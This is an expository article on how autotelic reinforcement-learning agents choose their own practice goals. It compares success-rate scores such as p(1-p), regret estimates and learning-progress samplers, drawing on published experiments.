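# Autotelic goal sampling in reinforcement learning: how agents choose their own goals by success rate or learning progress

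## What an autotelic agent is and what its goal sampler does

An autotelic agent is a reinforcement-learning agent that sets its own goals for practice. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that the agent receives more reward. Training usually runs in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task and ends in success or after a fixed number of steps. Ordinarily an engineer picks the task and writes the reward. An autotelic agent has a collection of possible tasks, and its goal sampler chooses which one it attempts next.

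The easiest reward to write is sparse and binary, giving 1 when the agent has done the task and 0 otherwise. It is also hard to learn from, since an agent that never succeeds gets the same signal whatever it does. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row, with no reward for getting close. A standard deep-learning algorithm solved this only up to 13 bits. Past about 40 bits, they argue, standard methods must fail, because the agent practically never reaches the target by luck among 2^40 possible rows. They also tried reward shaping, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal, but none of their shaped rewards led to success on three simulated robot-arm tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box,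 because clumsy pushes lowered its reward. Goal sampling keeps the binary reward and looks for goals at which the agent sometimes succeeds.

### Goals and competence

In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description that the agent can take as input and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function, which tests whether the agent has reached the goal. For a robot arm, the description might be the target coordinates of a block, and the test might check that the block lies within a set distance of them. For an agent in a text world, the description can be a sentence such as "grow any blue object", and the test is a yes/no classifier over states. An agent with only the description could pursue the goal but could not reward itself for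 reaching it. An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it could choose or receive.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input alongside the state, so one policy can be used for every goal in the space. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to Kaelbling (1993) and credit Schaul and colleagues (2015) with showing that a single neural network of this kind can generalize to goals it never trained on.

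Competence is the probability that the current policy achieves a given goal within one episode. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025), which trains a language model to predict the agent's own success, counts the starting situation as part of the goal, because in its text world "grow lion" is possible only in a scene that contains water. Competence can't be observed directly, so the agent estimates it from its success rate, the share of its attempts that worked. This estimate is imprecise when there are few attempts. For example, five successes in ten tries are consistent with a true competence anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

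Competence on one goal also changes when the agent practises another. This competence transfer follows almost automatically from sharing one network among all goals. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, call it a particularly strong assumption that training on one task leaves the others unchanged. Transfer can help. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, point out that picking up an apple and picking up a carrot take nearly the same actions if both are in the kitchen. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their robot arm learned faster when the goal varied between episodes than when it stayed the same, and advised training on many goals even when only one matters. Transfer can also hurt, when learning a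 new skill damages an old one. Competence estimates therefore become outdated while the agent practises other goals, and much of the work on goal samplers is about updating them efficiently.

### Two kinds of intrinsic motivation

"Autotelic" combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal). A survey by Colas and colleagues uses it for agents "intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". Intrinsic motivation is a psychology term for doing something without an outside reward, as children do when they play. The survey divides intrinsic motivation in machines into two kinds.

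In knowledge-based motivation, the agent keeps some model of what it expects to happen and earns a reward for surprise, for novelty, or for getting better at predicting. Researchers often add this reward to an external one to keep an agent exploring where external rewards are rare. Competence-based motivation is about control, and the agent earns its reward by reaching goals it set for itself. For example, a robot with a ball might earn a knowledge-based reward for a kick whose path it had predicted badly, and a competence-based reward for getting the ball into a corner it had picked beforehand. Autotelic agents use competence-based motivation, the only one of the two that requires goals.

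Learning progress is the rate at which an agent improves. It entered the field in the 1990s as a knowledge-based reward for improving predictions. In 2007, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed rewarding progress in competence instead, and goal samplers use this version.

### How much of this an "autotelic" agent really does

The survey gives a strict definition of an autotelic agent but soon relaxes it. It lists four things that an agent might learn besides the policy: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, how often to sample each, and how to test whether a goal has been achieved. It then calls any system autotelic if the agent does the sampling, even if engineers supplied the rest.

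In most systems in the literature, designers fix the goal space in advance (such as block positions within the gripper's reach or points inside a maze) and write the achievement test, and the agent only chooses among the goals. Colas and colleagues concede that this falls short of the open-ended learning that motivates the field. Sometimes whether a system counts as autotelic depends largely on how it is described. Agent57, a game-playing system, picks at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's own reward against a curiosity bonus. Its designers never speak of goals, but the survey counts it as autotelic if the weighting is treated as a goal and the part that picks it is considered part of the agent.

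Other systems do invent goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) describes agents that start in a text world with no goal representations and rely on a language model for them. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes each new goal as reward code, and a sampler chooses among these goals by learning progress. An agent that writes its own goals therefore still needs a sampler, which faces much the same problem as it would if the goals were supplied in advance.

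### The training loop

With the parts named, the loop is short:

1. The agent observes its starting state, and the goal sampler picks a goal.
2. The policy acts on that goal until the agent achieves it or runs out of steps.
3. The achievement test scores the attempt, 1 or 0, and the agent stores what happened in memory.
4. The learning algorithm draws a batch of stored experience and updates the policy.
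5. The sampler updates its competence estimates from the result.
6. The sampler picks again, using the new estimates.

Agents that learn their own goal representations or achievement tests update them in the same pass. The methods differ most in step 5. The sampler's choices determine which goals produce new evidence, so a goal that looked hopeless early on may never be tried again, even after the agent has learned everything it needs to achieve it. Designers therefore commonly mix in some uniform sampling, which gives every goal an equal chance of being chosen.

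Many agents add hindsight relabelling between steps 3 and 4, which means they treat the outcome they reached as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their algorithm stores each episode at least twice, once with the original goal and again with goals that the agent did reach, and trains on all the copies. This requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from behaviour aimed at something else. With relabelling, the bit-flipping agent solved problems of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. The simulated arm solved all three of its tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing) almost perfectly, after solving none of them without relabelling.

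The sampler chooses the goal for each episode, and relabelling lets the agent learn more from that episode. The two can be combined, but a fair comparison of samplers has to use the same relabelling method throughout. A relabelled success should not count towards the competence estimate, because the policy was pursuing a different goal during that episode.

### Why the choice of goal matters

In a large goal space, the agent learns little or nothing from practising many of the goals. It has already mastered some, and practising them again does little except guard against forgetting. Others are too hard for now but will become learnable once the agent has more basic skills. Some are impossible, and some depend on chance, so the agent occasionally succeeds but can never improve. Goals expressed in language make the problem worse because impossible goals are as easy to phrase as possible ones;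 Teodorescu and colleagues mention changing the colour of the sky.

Gaven and colleagues built a text world with about 20 million combinations of instruction and scene. Of these, 80% are impossible and 0.1% require growing a carnivore, the hardest achievable task. An agent that samples uniformly from them therefore spends four in five episodes on goals that no policy could achieve, and gets a carnivore goal in about one episode in a thousand.

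These kinds of goal can produce the same record of successes and failures. An agent fails every time at an impossible goal, but also at one that is only too hard for now. It succeeds about half the time at a half-learned skill, and also at a goal decided by a coin toss. Samplers that score goals by success rate, for instance with the learnability score $p(1-p)$, which peaks at a success rate of one half, will therefore score the coin toss as highly as the half-learned skill. Samplers that score by learning progress can in principle tell these two apart, since the success rate on a coin toss has no trend. Before the first success, neither score separates impossible goals from those that are only too hard for now, and Pappalardo and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for using a language model.

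### What the sampler is trying to maximise

The usual objective is the average competence over the goal space after a fixed budget of training. In the notation of Gaven and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim U(G)}\left[C_\pi(g)\right],$$

where $G$ is the goal space, $U(G)$ gives every goal the same weight, and $C_\pi(g)$ is the competence of policy $\pi$ on goal $g$. The best sampler is the one that leaves the agent with the highest $J$ after $T$ episodes. Pappalardo and colleagues use a more general form in which each task carries its own weight, so that the designer can care about one target task, about all of them equally, or anything in between.

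Only the final policy counts in this objective. An episode's worth therefore includes its effects on other goals and on later learning, so a goal that nobody cares about may still be worth practicing if it helps the agent learn others. Computing that worth exactly would require retraining the agent many times under different schedules, which takes far more computation than the sampler could save. Practical samplers instead use a stand-in that they can compute during a single run, and the debate over the two families of scores is about which stand-in is better.

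The uniform average also has a drawback, since even a perfect agent scores only 0.2 when 80% of goals are impossible. Gaven and colleagues instead average success over four families of achievable goals, which gives the carnivore family a quarter of the weight although it makes up a thousandth of the goal space. This seems sensible, but it differs from the objective in the formula and favours samplers that find rare goals.

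### Measuring sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much competence the agent gains per episode or per step of interaction. Researchers test the policy at intervals, plot the success rate against training time, and reduce the curve to one of a few numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If $m_k$ is the success rate measured at training time $t_k$, the time to a threshold $\tau$ is

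$$T_\tau = \min\{t_k : m_k > \tau\},$$

and the area under the learning curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{k} \frac{m_k + m_{k+1}}{2}\,(t_{k+1} - t_k).$$

The third number is the success rate at the end of training. It doesn't measure how fast an agent learns, so two agents can score the same even if one needed ten times as much practice.

Time to threshold and cumulative regret can give very different impressions of the same run. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on a curriculum method for robotic manipulation, reports both. Cumulative regret is the sum over training of one minus the success rate, which is roughly the area above the success-rate curve, so lower is better. On the paper's hardest block-handling task, the new method crossed the threshold after 75 epochs (fixed blocks of training) and no rival crossed it, so its advantage in time to threshold is unlimited. Its regret was only modestly lower,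 at 88.5 against a little over 95. Thresholds are also sensitive to noise. Near 90% success, a test of 64 attempts has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a lucky test can make the agent seem to have mastered the task earlier than it did.

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, note that researchers may measure time in episodes, actions, processor time or hours on the clock. The choice matters for goal samplers because a success ends an episode early, so episodes spent on easy goals take fewer steps. They also distinguish three ways to account for training on intermediate tasks and for building the curriculum: count neither, count only the training, or count both.

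Much of what it takes to build a goal sampler goes into measurement episodes, in which the agent attempts goals only so that the sampler can update its estimates. These don't include the tests researchers run to draw the learning curve, which are the same for every method compared. Gaven and colleagues trained their agent on a space of 25,000 goals. Testing every goal once per 1,000 training episodes would take 25 test episodes for each training episode, and a single attempt per goal would still give a very poor estimate. They judged goal-by-goal testing too resource-intensive to run at all. A learning curve plotted against training episodes alone would leave out the measurement episodes, so a sampler that tests constantly would appear to use as few episodes as one that never tests.

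## Choosing goals by success rate

The simplest way to use success rates is to skip the goals that the agent always or never achieves and practise the ones in between. These are called goals of intermediate difficulty, and they give the agent some successes to reinforce and some failures to compare them with. The rule works only if practising the current goals lets the agent occasionally reach a few neighbouring ones, so that new goals enter the middle range as old ones leave it. Florensa, Held and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). They also make a second important assumption, that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably.

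### Three early methods

Their method, Goal GAN, trains a neural network to generate goals whose success rate lies in a band, which they set at 0.1 to 0.9. A GAN (generative adversarial network) is a pair of networks: a generator that produces samples, and a discriminator that learns to tell them apart from the kind of sample the designer wants. Before training starts, the untrained policy moves around, and the generator learns to output places that it reached, so the first goals are feasible. In each iteration, the generator proposes goals, and the algorithm mixes in older ones (a third of the total) so that the agent doesn't forget them. The policy trains on the mixture. The algorithm then labels each goal 1 if the share of successful attempts at it is inside the band and 0 otherwise. The discriminator learns to recognise goals with label 1, and the generator learns to produce goals that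 the discriminator accepts.

Florensa and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any given point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, the robot learned faster with Goal GAN than with uniform sampling, which wasted too many attempts on goals out of reach. It also learned faster than with the researchers' own adaptation of an older learning-progress method. Any lower edge of the band below 0.25 and any upper edge above 0.75 gave basically the same result. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the band, but the robot did nearly as well as one that practised only goals from the band. The researchers found those goals by testing random ones and discarding the rest, which took orders of magnitude more labelling. The learning curves count rounds of new goals, not episodes, so they don't show how many episodes the labelling took.

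*Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) samples goals equally often from every level of difficulty, rather than from one band of success rates. Its Setter-Solver method has three networks: the solver is the agent, the judge predicts the probability that the solver will achieve a given goal, and the setter generates goals. In each round, the algorithm draws a desired success probability uniformly between 0 and 1, and the setter turns it and random noise into a goal. The solver attempts the goal, and the judge learns from whether it succeeds. The setter then learns from three penalties. The feasibility penalty grows with the gap between the judge's prediction and the desired probability. The validity penalty favours goals like those the solver has already reached, and the coverage penalty discourages goals that are too similar to each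 other.

Setter-Solver needs only one attempt per goal because its judge generalises across goals, whereas Goal GAN needs several to decide whether a goal is in the band. In a simulated 3D room, the two methods tied on reaching locations. Setter-Solver did better at finding colours, where most goals the setter can express are impossible and Goal GAN drifted towards goals that were too easy. These results are averages of only three runs. In ablations (tests with one component removed), the solver needed all three penalties to find pairs of colours. In a grid world about combining objects, it needed the validity and coverage penalties, while the feasibility penalty only made results more consistent. In that environment, at least, keeping goals possible and varied mattered more than getting their difficulty right.

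Zhang and colleagues estimate a goal's difficulty without counting successes. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given state while pursuing a given goal. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) trains several such networks independently. The sampler computes the standard deviation of their predictions for each candidate goal and favours the candidates with the widest spread. The agent attempts the chosen goal, and the networks train on the resulting experience. The predictions tend to be similar for goals that the agent always or never reaches, so the spread is widest for goals it reaches only some of the time. The method needs extra computation for the additional networks, but no separate episodes to measure success. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for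 Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) later derived much the same rule as an approximation to an objective from information theory, in the limit of infinitely many networks.

### The learnability score

A success-rate band gives a goal at 15% success the same weight as one at 50%. The learnability score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, gives more weight to goals closer to 50%. It has two short derivations.

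The first treats an attempt as a random variable $X$ that equals 1 on success, with probability $p$, and 0 on failure. Since $X^2 = X$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This function has slope $1-2p$, so it peaks at $p = 0.5$ with a value of 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and to zero at 0 and 1. On this reading, the sampler favors goals on which the agent's results vary most.

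The second derivation starts from how policies learn. Common algorithms make an action more likely if the outcome was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the agent's expectation is accurate, so that it expects $p$. A success then produces a signal of $1-p$, and happens with probability $p$. A failure produces a signal of $-p$, and happens with probability $1-p$. The average size of the signal, ignoring its sign, is

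$$\mathbb{E}\,|X - p| = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is twice the learnability score. A goal at 50% success gives an average signal of 0.5, and a goal at 99% gives about 0.02, so an episode on the mastered goal moves the policy far less. This derivation concerns how much the policy changes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the good surprises follow different actions from the bad ones.

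In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret the product $p(1-p)$ as an expected gain: $p$ is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the most that its success rate on the goal could still rise. For the theory, they cite the "proximal curriculum" work of Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), who showed in two simple learning settings that picking the task with the highest $p(1-p)$ maximises the expected improvement from that training step. This result is greedy: it covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't account for goals that are worth practising because they help the agent learn others.

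The score is also hard to estimate from few attempts. After a single attempt the observed success rate is either 0 or 1, so the estimated learnability is always zero, whatever the true competence. Even with ten attempts, a goal with a true competence of 5% produces no successes about 60% of the time, and then scores the same as an impossible goal. A sampler therefore needs many attempts per goal, or a way to share information between goals. Despite this, the idea has spread beyond robots and mazes, and a later section covers its use in choosing maths problems for language models.

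### Regret and its estimates

Rutherford and colleagues work on unsupervised environment design, in which a program generates training levels (mazes, for example) for an agent. Choosing a level poses the same problem as choosing a goal. The leading methods in that field aim for levels with high regret, the gap between what the best possible policy would earn on a level and what the current policy earns:

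$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for that level, and $U_\theta$ the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An impossible level has zero regret, because the best policy fails too, and so does a mastered one. Regret would be an excellent score if anyone could compute it, but that requires the best policy for every level.

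Practical methods therefore estimate regret, usually in one of two ways. Positive value loss is the average amount by which results exceeded the value function's predictions over the steps of an episode, with shortfalls counted as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the value function's predictions from the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. Both estimates are unreliable if the value function is inaccurate.

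To check two estimates of regret, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulated environment in which a robot finds its way past obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1 and compared each level's estimated regret with the agent's success rate on it. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much scatter that solved levels often scored highly too. They hypothesize that the value function predicts badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

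The correlations are fairly weak evidence for the claim that regret estimates track success rate. What the methods actually stored for training is stronger evidence. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and replays those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small changes to high-scoring levels to get new ones. Averaged over training, their stores looked like this:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
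|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selected by $p(1-p)$ | 0.59 | 0.22 |

The regret-based methods had picked levels that the agent could mostly solve already, and that were about as learnable as random ones.

The replacement, Sampling For Learnability, generates thousands of random levels at regular intervals, runs the current policy on each for a fixed number of steps, computes $p(1-p)$, and stores the highest-scoring levels. The agent trains on these until the next refresh. In some environments, half of its training levels are new random ones instead.

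Rutherford and colleagues compared the new sampler with PLR, ACCEL and uniform random levels in JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, and the maze environment Minigrid. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the world vary from task to task, they compared it only with PLR and random levels. They ran five or ten seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) in each environment. Besides the usual hand-designed test levels, they used a harsher test, in which they sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent again on those. With one robot, all methods had similar success averaged over all levels, but the new sampler did better on the worst ones. In Minigrid, most methods were close on the hand-designed levels, and the new sampler again did better on the worst ones. It clearly outperformed the other methods with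 four robots and in XLand-Minigrid. Its advantage disappeared on Minigrid levels with half as many walls, as one would expect if uniform sampling is enough for easy problems.

They also tested a version of regret that used information normally unavailable to the agent, scoring levels by $1-p$ and sampling only levels known to be solvable. With one robot, it did as well as learnability, so regret is a reasonable target and the problem was in estimating it. A sampler that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than $p(1-p)$, but it still beat all the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, while moving it to 0.99 hurt a lot. Like Goal GAN's insensitivity to the edges of its band, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from excluding levels the agent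 always fails or always solves, and that the exact curve adds less.

The agent spends most of its environment steps on measuring success rates. With the listed settings, each refresh in one-robot JaxNav uses 5,000 levels times 2,000 steps, or 10 million steps, and the agent then trains for about 6.6 million steps before the next refresh. In Minigrid, each refresh takes 50 million steps for the same amount of training. The measurement steps take little time in this set-up, because up to 25,000 copies of the environment run in parallel on a graphics processor and the algorithm computes no policy updates from them. One Minigrid iteration took 35 seconds of training and 2.2 seconds of measurement. A full Minigrid run took 28.5 minutes, compared with 28.2 minutes for uniform sampling.

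The comparisons match methods by computing time or number of training updates, not total steps. With four robots they match updates, and a run took about 25 hours on one type of graphics card, compared with 18 for ACCEL, which makes that win somewhat less impressive. On a physical robot or a slow simulator, the measurement steps would take much longer than the training, and Rutherford and colleagues warn that users must account for them.

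In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) accept that the common estimates of regret are coarse, but try to repair them instead of simply adopting the score. They add to positive value loss the error of a network that predicts what the environment will do next, arguing that regret also depends on how well the agent understands its surroundings. They also add a bonus for co-learnability, the average drop in estimated difficulty on other tasks after the agent practises a given task. This bonus is a rare attempt to include competence transfer in the score, but a crude one, because it credits a task with any improvement that follows it. On Minigrid mazes, their agent solved 22% more test levels than ACCEL, in relative terms, after the same number of updates and with 6% more computing time. They compare their method with Sampling For Learnability only in JaxNav with several robots, so the Minigrid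 results don't settle whether it is better to repair regret or replace it.

### Intermediate competence in a text world

In environment design, the levels come from outside the agent, whereas an autotelic agent chooses its own goals. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested choosing goals by success rate with an autotelic agent in ScienceWorld, a text environment with simulated physics. The agent is in a kitchen and picks among goals it has already come across, such as an open freezer or a sink containing water. The hardest goals are freezing and boiling water, which require getting water first. One version of the agent picks goals with a weight that peaks at 50% competence, plus a constant that keeps every goal's chance above zero.

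This version reached an average score of 87.3 over all goals, against 71.9 for the basic agent with uniform sampling, over ten seeds. The comparison overstates the effect of the goal sampler, because the better agent also had two exploration aids: random actions at the end of an episode, and the option to pursue a second goal after the first. An agent with both aids and uniform sampling scored 77.8, so the goal sampler accounts for about 9.5 points. On the hard goals the gap was larger, 76.4 against 55.5, but each figure varied by about 40 points either way, too much for ten seeds to establish a difference with any confidence.

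Weighting by intermediate competence when choosing which stored experience to train on made hardly any difference, so the benefit seems to come from what the agent does in the environment. In another test, the agent sampled uniformly from 14 real goals and 100 impossible ones, which asked for substances with made-up names. It scored 67.7, not significantly below the basic agent. While failing to find a made-up substance, it still reached some real goals, and a simulated companion told it which ones. Impossible goals waste far less practice when the agent has good hindsight relabelling than when it learns only from the goal it was aiming at.

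### Two newer ways to measure difficulty

All of these methods evaluate a goal by the agent's current performance, whereas ULEE, introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), uses the agent's performance after it has had some time to adapt. ULEE trains a policy that doesn't receive the goal as an input. The agent attempts the same goal over a series of consecutive episodes and has to infer the goal from the rewards, using its memory of what happened. Difficulty is one minus the success rate over the last few episodes, so early failures don't raise a goal's difficulty.

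Running a whole series of attempts for every candidate goal would be impractical, so a separate network learns to predict difficulty from recent results. A second policy, rewarded for finding goals with high predicted difficulty, supplies the candidates. The sampler then picks at random among candidates whose predicted difficulty is between 0.1 and 0.9, the same range Goal GAN used.

After training on XLand-MiniGrid without outside rewards, the ULEE agent reached more than twice as many new goals within 20 episodes as either a random policy or an agent pre-trained with DIAYN, an older method. When Pappalardo measured difficulty on first attempts instead, the agent did worse, and the gap widened on harder benchmarks. This is direct evidence for measuring difficulty after adaptation, though from only four seeds. The first-attempt version did worse even though its step count left out the extra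 episodes it needed for measurement. The reported curves also leave out the steps taken by ULEE's goal-finding policy, which would add 25%. Even with those extra steps, the agent failed on the hardest tasks, earning nothing on 60% of test tasks in two of the three benchmarks.

An agent that learns a model of its environment can use the model to test how well it would do on a goal. In *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train two simulated robot arms to bend a cable into a target shape. A set of networks learns to predict how the cable will move. Before each block of training, the algorithm takes 5,000 shapes that the cable has already been in and has the current policy attempt each one five times inside the learned model. An attempt succeeds if it gets within 20 millimetres of the target, and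 the algorithm keeps the shapes where the closest distance, averaged over the five attempts, is between 20 and 30 millimetres. From these it picks 20 goals that are far apart, with some preference for shapes on which the networks' predictions differ.

Liang and colleagues choose goals that the policy, on average, narrowly misses. Goal GAN would reject many of these goals because the policy succeeds at them too rarely. Liang and colleagues can use them because their reward also rises as the cable gets closer to the target, so the robot arms can learn from a near miss. The approach needs a meaningful measure of distance to the goal, which a sentence like "grow a lion" doesn't provide. Without the difficulty filter, learning was unstable over three seeds, and it collapsed when every episode began with a straight cable. The complete system succeeded on all 30 tasks with real cables, but a conventional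 controller takes over for the last few centimetres, so that result is weak evidence about the goal sampler.

### Sampling by novelty

A sampler can also ignore difficulty and prefer goals that the agent has rarely visited. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) show how novelty alone can fail, using an agent that starts each episode in one of two sealed rooms. The least-visited places are in the room where it seldom starts, so on most episodes a pure novelty sampler picks goals it can't reach. SUN instead multiplies novelty by reachability, scoring each goal as $V(s,g)/n_g$, where $V(s,g)$ is the value function's estimate of how surely and quickly the agent can get from its current state $s$ to the goal $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of earlier visits to $g$. In two grid worlds, this cut the selection of unreachable goals roughly eightfold compared with novelty alone. Over a wider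 set of environments with 20 seeds each, the agent covered about 86% of the space on average over training, against 79% for AdaGoal, which picks the goal on which value networks disagree most, and 40% for random exploration. AdaGoal kept choosing unreachable goals because disagreement about such a goal fades only after many failed attempts, which is evidence against using value disagreement to measure difficulty. However, high coverage doesn't guarantee competence, since an agent that has been everywhere once may not be able to return reliably. Counting visits also stops working with inputs such as camera images, where almost every state is new.

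### Goals decided by chance

The main weakness of success-rate sampling is that it cannot distinguish a half-learned goal from a coin-toss goal, which the agent achieves half the time by chance, whatever it does. A coin-toss goal's learnability stays at the maximum of 0.25, while the scores of half-learned goals fall as the agent masters them. A sampler that keeps only the top scorers will therefore fill its store with coin-toss goals as training goes on. The agent learns nothing from practising them because, although the average surprise is still large, good and bad surprises follow the same actions equally often, so the updates change the policy at random.

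Milder cases are probably more common. If chance limits even a perfect agent to 70% success on some goal, that goal keeps a learnability of 0.21 after the agent has nothing left to learn. A goal at 20% success with plenty of room to improve has a learnability of only 0.16.

Goal GAN has the same weakness, but the assumption that every reachable goal can be reached reliably hides it. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments with yes/no outcomes, so they did not measure the weakness's effect. For environments with graded rewards, they suggest scoring a level by the variance of the reward over repeated attempts, but that variance would include the environment's own randomness, so the score would have the same problem.

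Learning progress (next section) avoids the trap in principle, and a later section compares it with intermediate difficulty in the game Craftax. Value disagreement should avoid it too, because once the networks have trained on enough attempts at a coin-toss goal, they all predict about one half. The spread between their predictions then shrinks even though the outcomes remain unpredictable.

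## Choosing goals by learning progress

A success rate measures an agent's competence at one moment, so it doesn't show whether practice is helping. Learning progress (LP) compares competence at two moments, so the agent can use it to distinguish a goal it has partly learned from one whose outcome is random.

### From better predictions to better skills

Choosing goals by learning progress comes from work on agents that learn to predict their surroundings. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding such an agent when its predictions improve. Rewarding surprise would be simpler, but random events never stop being surprising. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological theories of curiosity, gives the example of a screen that switches at random between black and white. An agent that seeks intermediate competence would get stuck on the screen,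 as it would on a coin-toss goal, but an agent that seeks improvement would move on.

*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, gives a simple way to measure progress in prediction:

$$\hat{\zeta} = \mathcal{L}(\hat{T}^{-k}; D) - \mathcal{L}(\hat{T}; D).$$

Here $D$ is everything the agent has observed, $\hat{T}$ is the model it learned from all of $D$, $\hat{T}^{-k}$ is the model it would have learned without the last $k$ observations, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a model's prediction error on all of $D$. If the last $k$ observations improved the model, the older model has a higher error and $\hat{\zeta}$ is positive. The error alone would be a poor guide to how much the agent can still learn, because randomness makes some error unavoidable and the agent doesn't know how much.

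In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used progress in prediction to direct a robot's exploration. Their method divides the robot's possible situations into regions, tracks how well the robot is learning in each, and picks the region with the largest recent gain. Later versions choose regions at random, favoring those with high progress.

In the same year, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed measuring progress in competence instead of prediction. The distinction matters because a robot might learn to predict exactly where its clumsy kicks send the ball without getting any better at aiming. In 2010, Stout and Barto used progress in competence to choose which skill an agent should practise. Colas and colleagues cite nine papers from 2013 to 2021 that sample goals this way.

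### Defining progress on a goal

The learning progress of goal $g$ is its competence after $k$ more episodes of training minus its competence now:

$$LP_k(g) = C_{\pi_{t+k}}(g) - C_{\pi_t}(g),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ episodes. The agent cannot compute this when it has to choose a goal, because the later policy doesn't exist yet. It could train a copy of itself for $k$ episodes on each goal and compare the results, but with a thousand goals and $k = 100$, a single decision would cost 100,000 episodes.

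Samplers therefore use past progress, $C_{\pi_t}(g) - C_{\pi_{t-k}}(g)$, on the assumption that an agent that has been improving on a goal will keep improving on it. This works best in the middle of a learning curve, because a goal that is about to become learnable has no past progress, while a goal that the agent has just mastered still has plenty.

Most samplers also drop the sign and use absolute learning progress (ALP):

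$$ALP(g) = \left|C_{\pi_t}(g) - C_{\pi_{t-k}}(g)\right|.$$

Samplers use the absolute value of learning progress because agents can forget skills. When an agent is losing a skill, its signed progress is negative, so a sampler that looks for positive progress would avoid the goal just when the agent needs to practice it. With the absolute value, the agent practices a goal as much when its success rate is falling as when it is rising equally fast.

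Neither version tracks why competence changed, so if practice on one goal improves competence on another, the progress is attributed to the second goal. Pappalardo and colleagues analyse what such a local measure leaves out, and a later section covers their argument.

### When it is best to practise the fastest-improving goal

Lopes and Oudeyer (2012) studied the choice between goals as the problem of a "strategic student", who has a fixed amount of time to divide among several topics and wants the highest average score. If topic $i$ yields a score of $f_i(t_i)$ after $t_i$ hours of study, the student must maximise

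$$\sum_i f_i(t_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i = T.$$

The greedy strategy is to spend each hour on the topic where that hour adds most. It is optimal if the topics are independent and each has diminishing returns, meaning that every hour on a topic adds no more than the one before. Because the gains within a topic never increase, a student who always takes the largest available gain will have collected the $T$ largest gains across all topics after $T$ hours, and no other plan can beat that total.

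When topics overlap, so that studying one teaches part of another, the corresponding condition is submodularity, which means that learning any given thing adds the same or less to the score when the student already knows more. By a 1978 theorem cited in the 2014 survey, if the total score is submodular and never falls with more study, the greedy strategy achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

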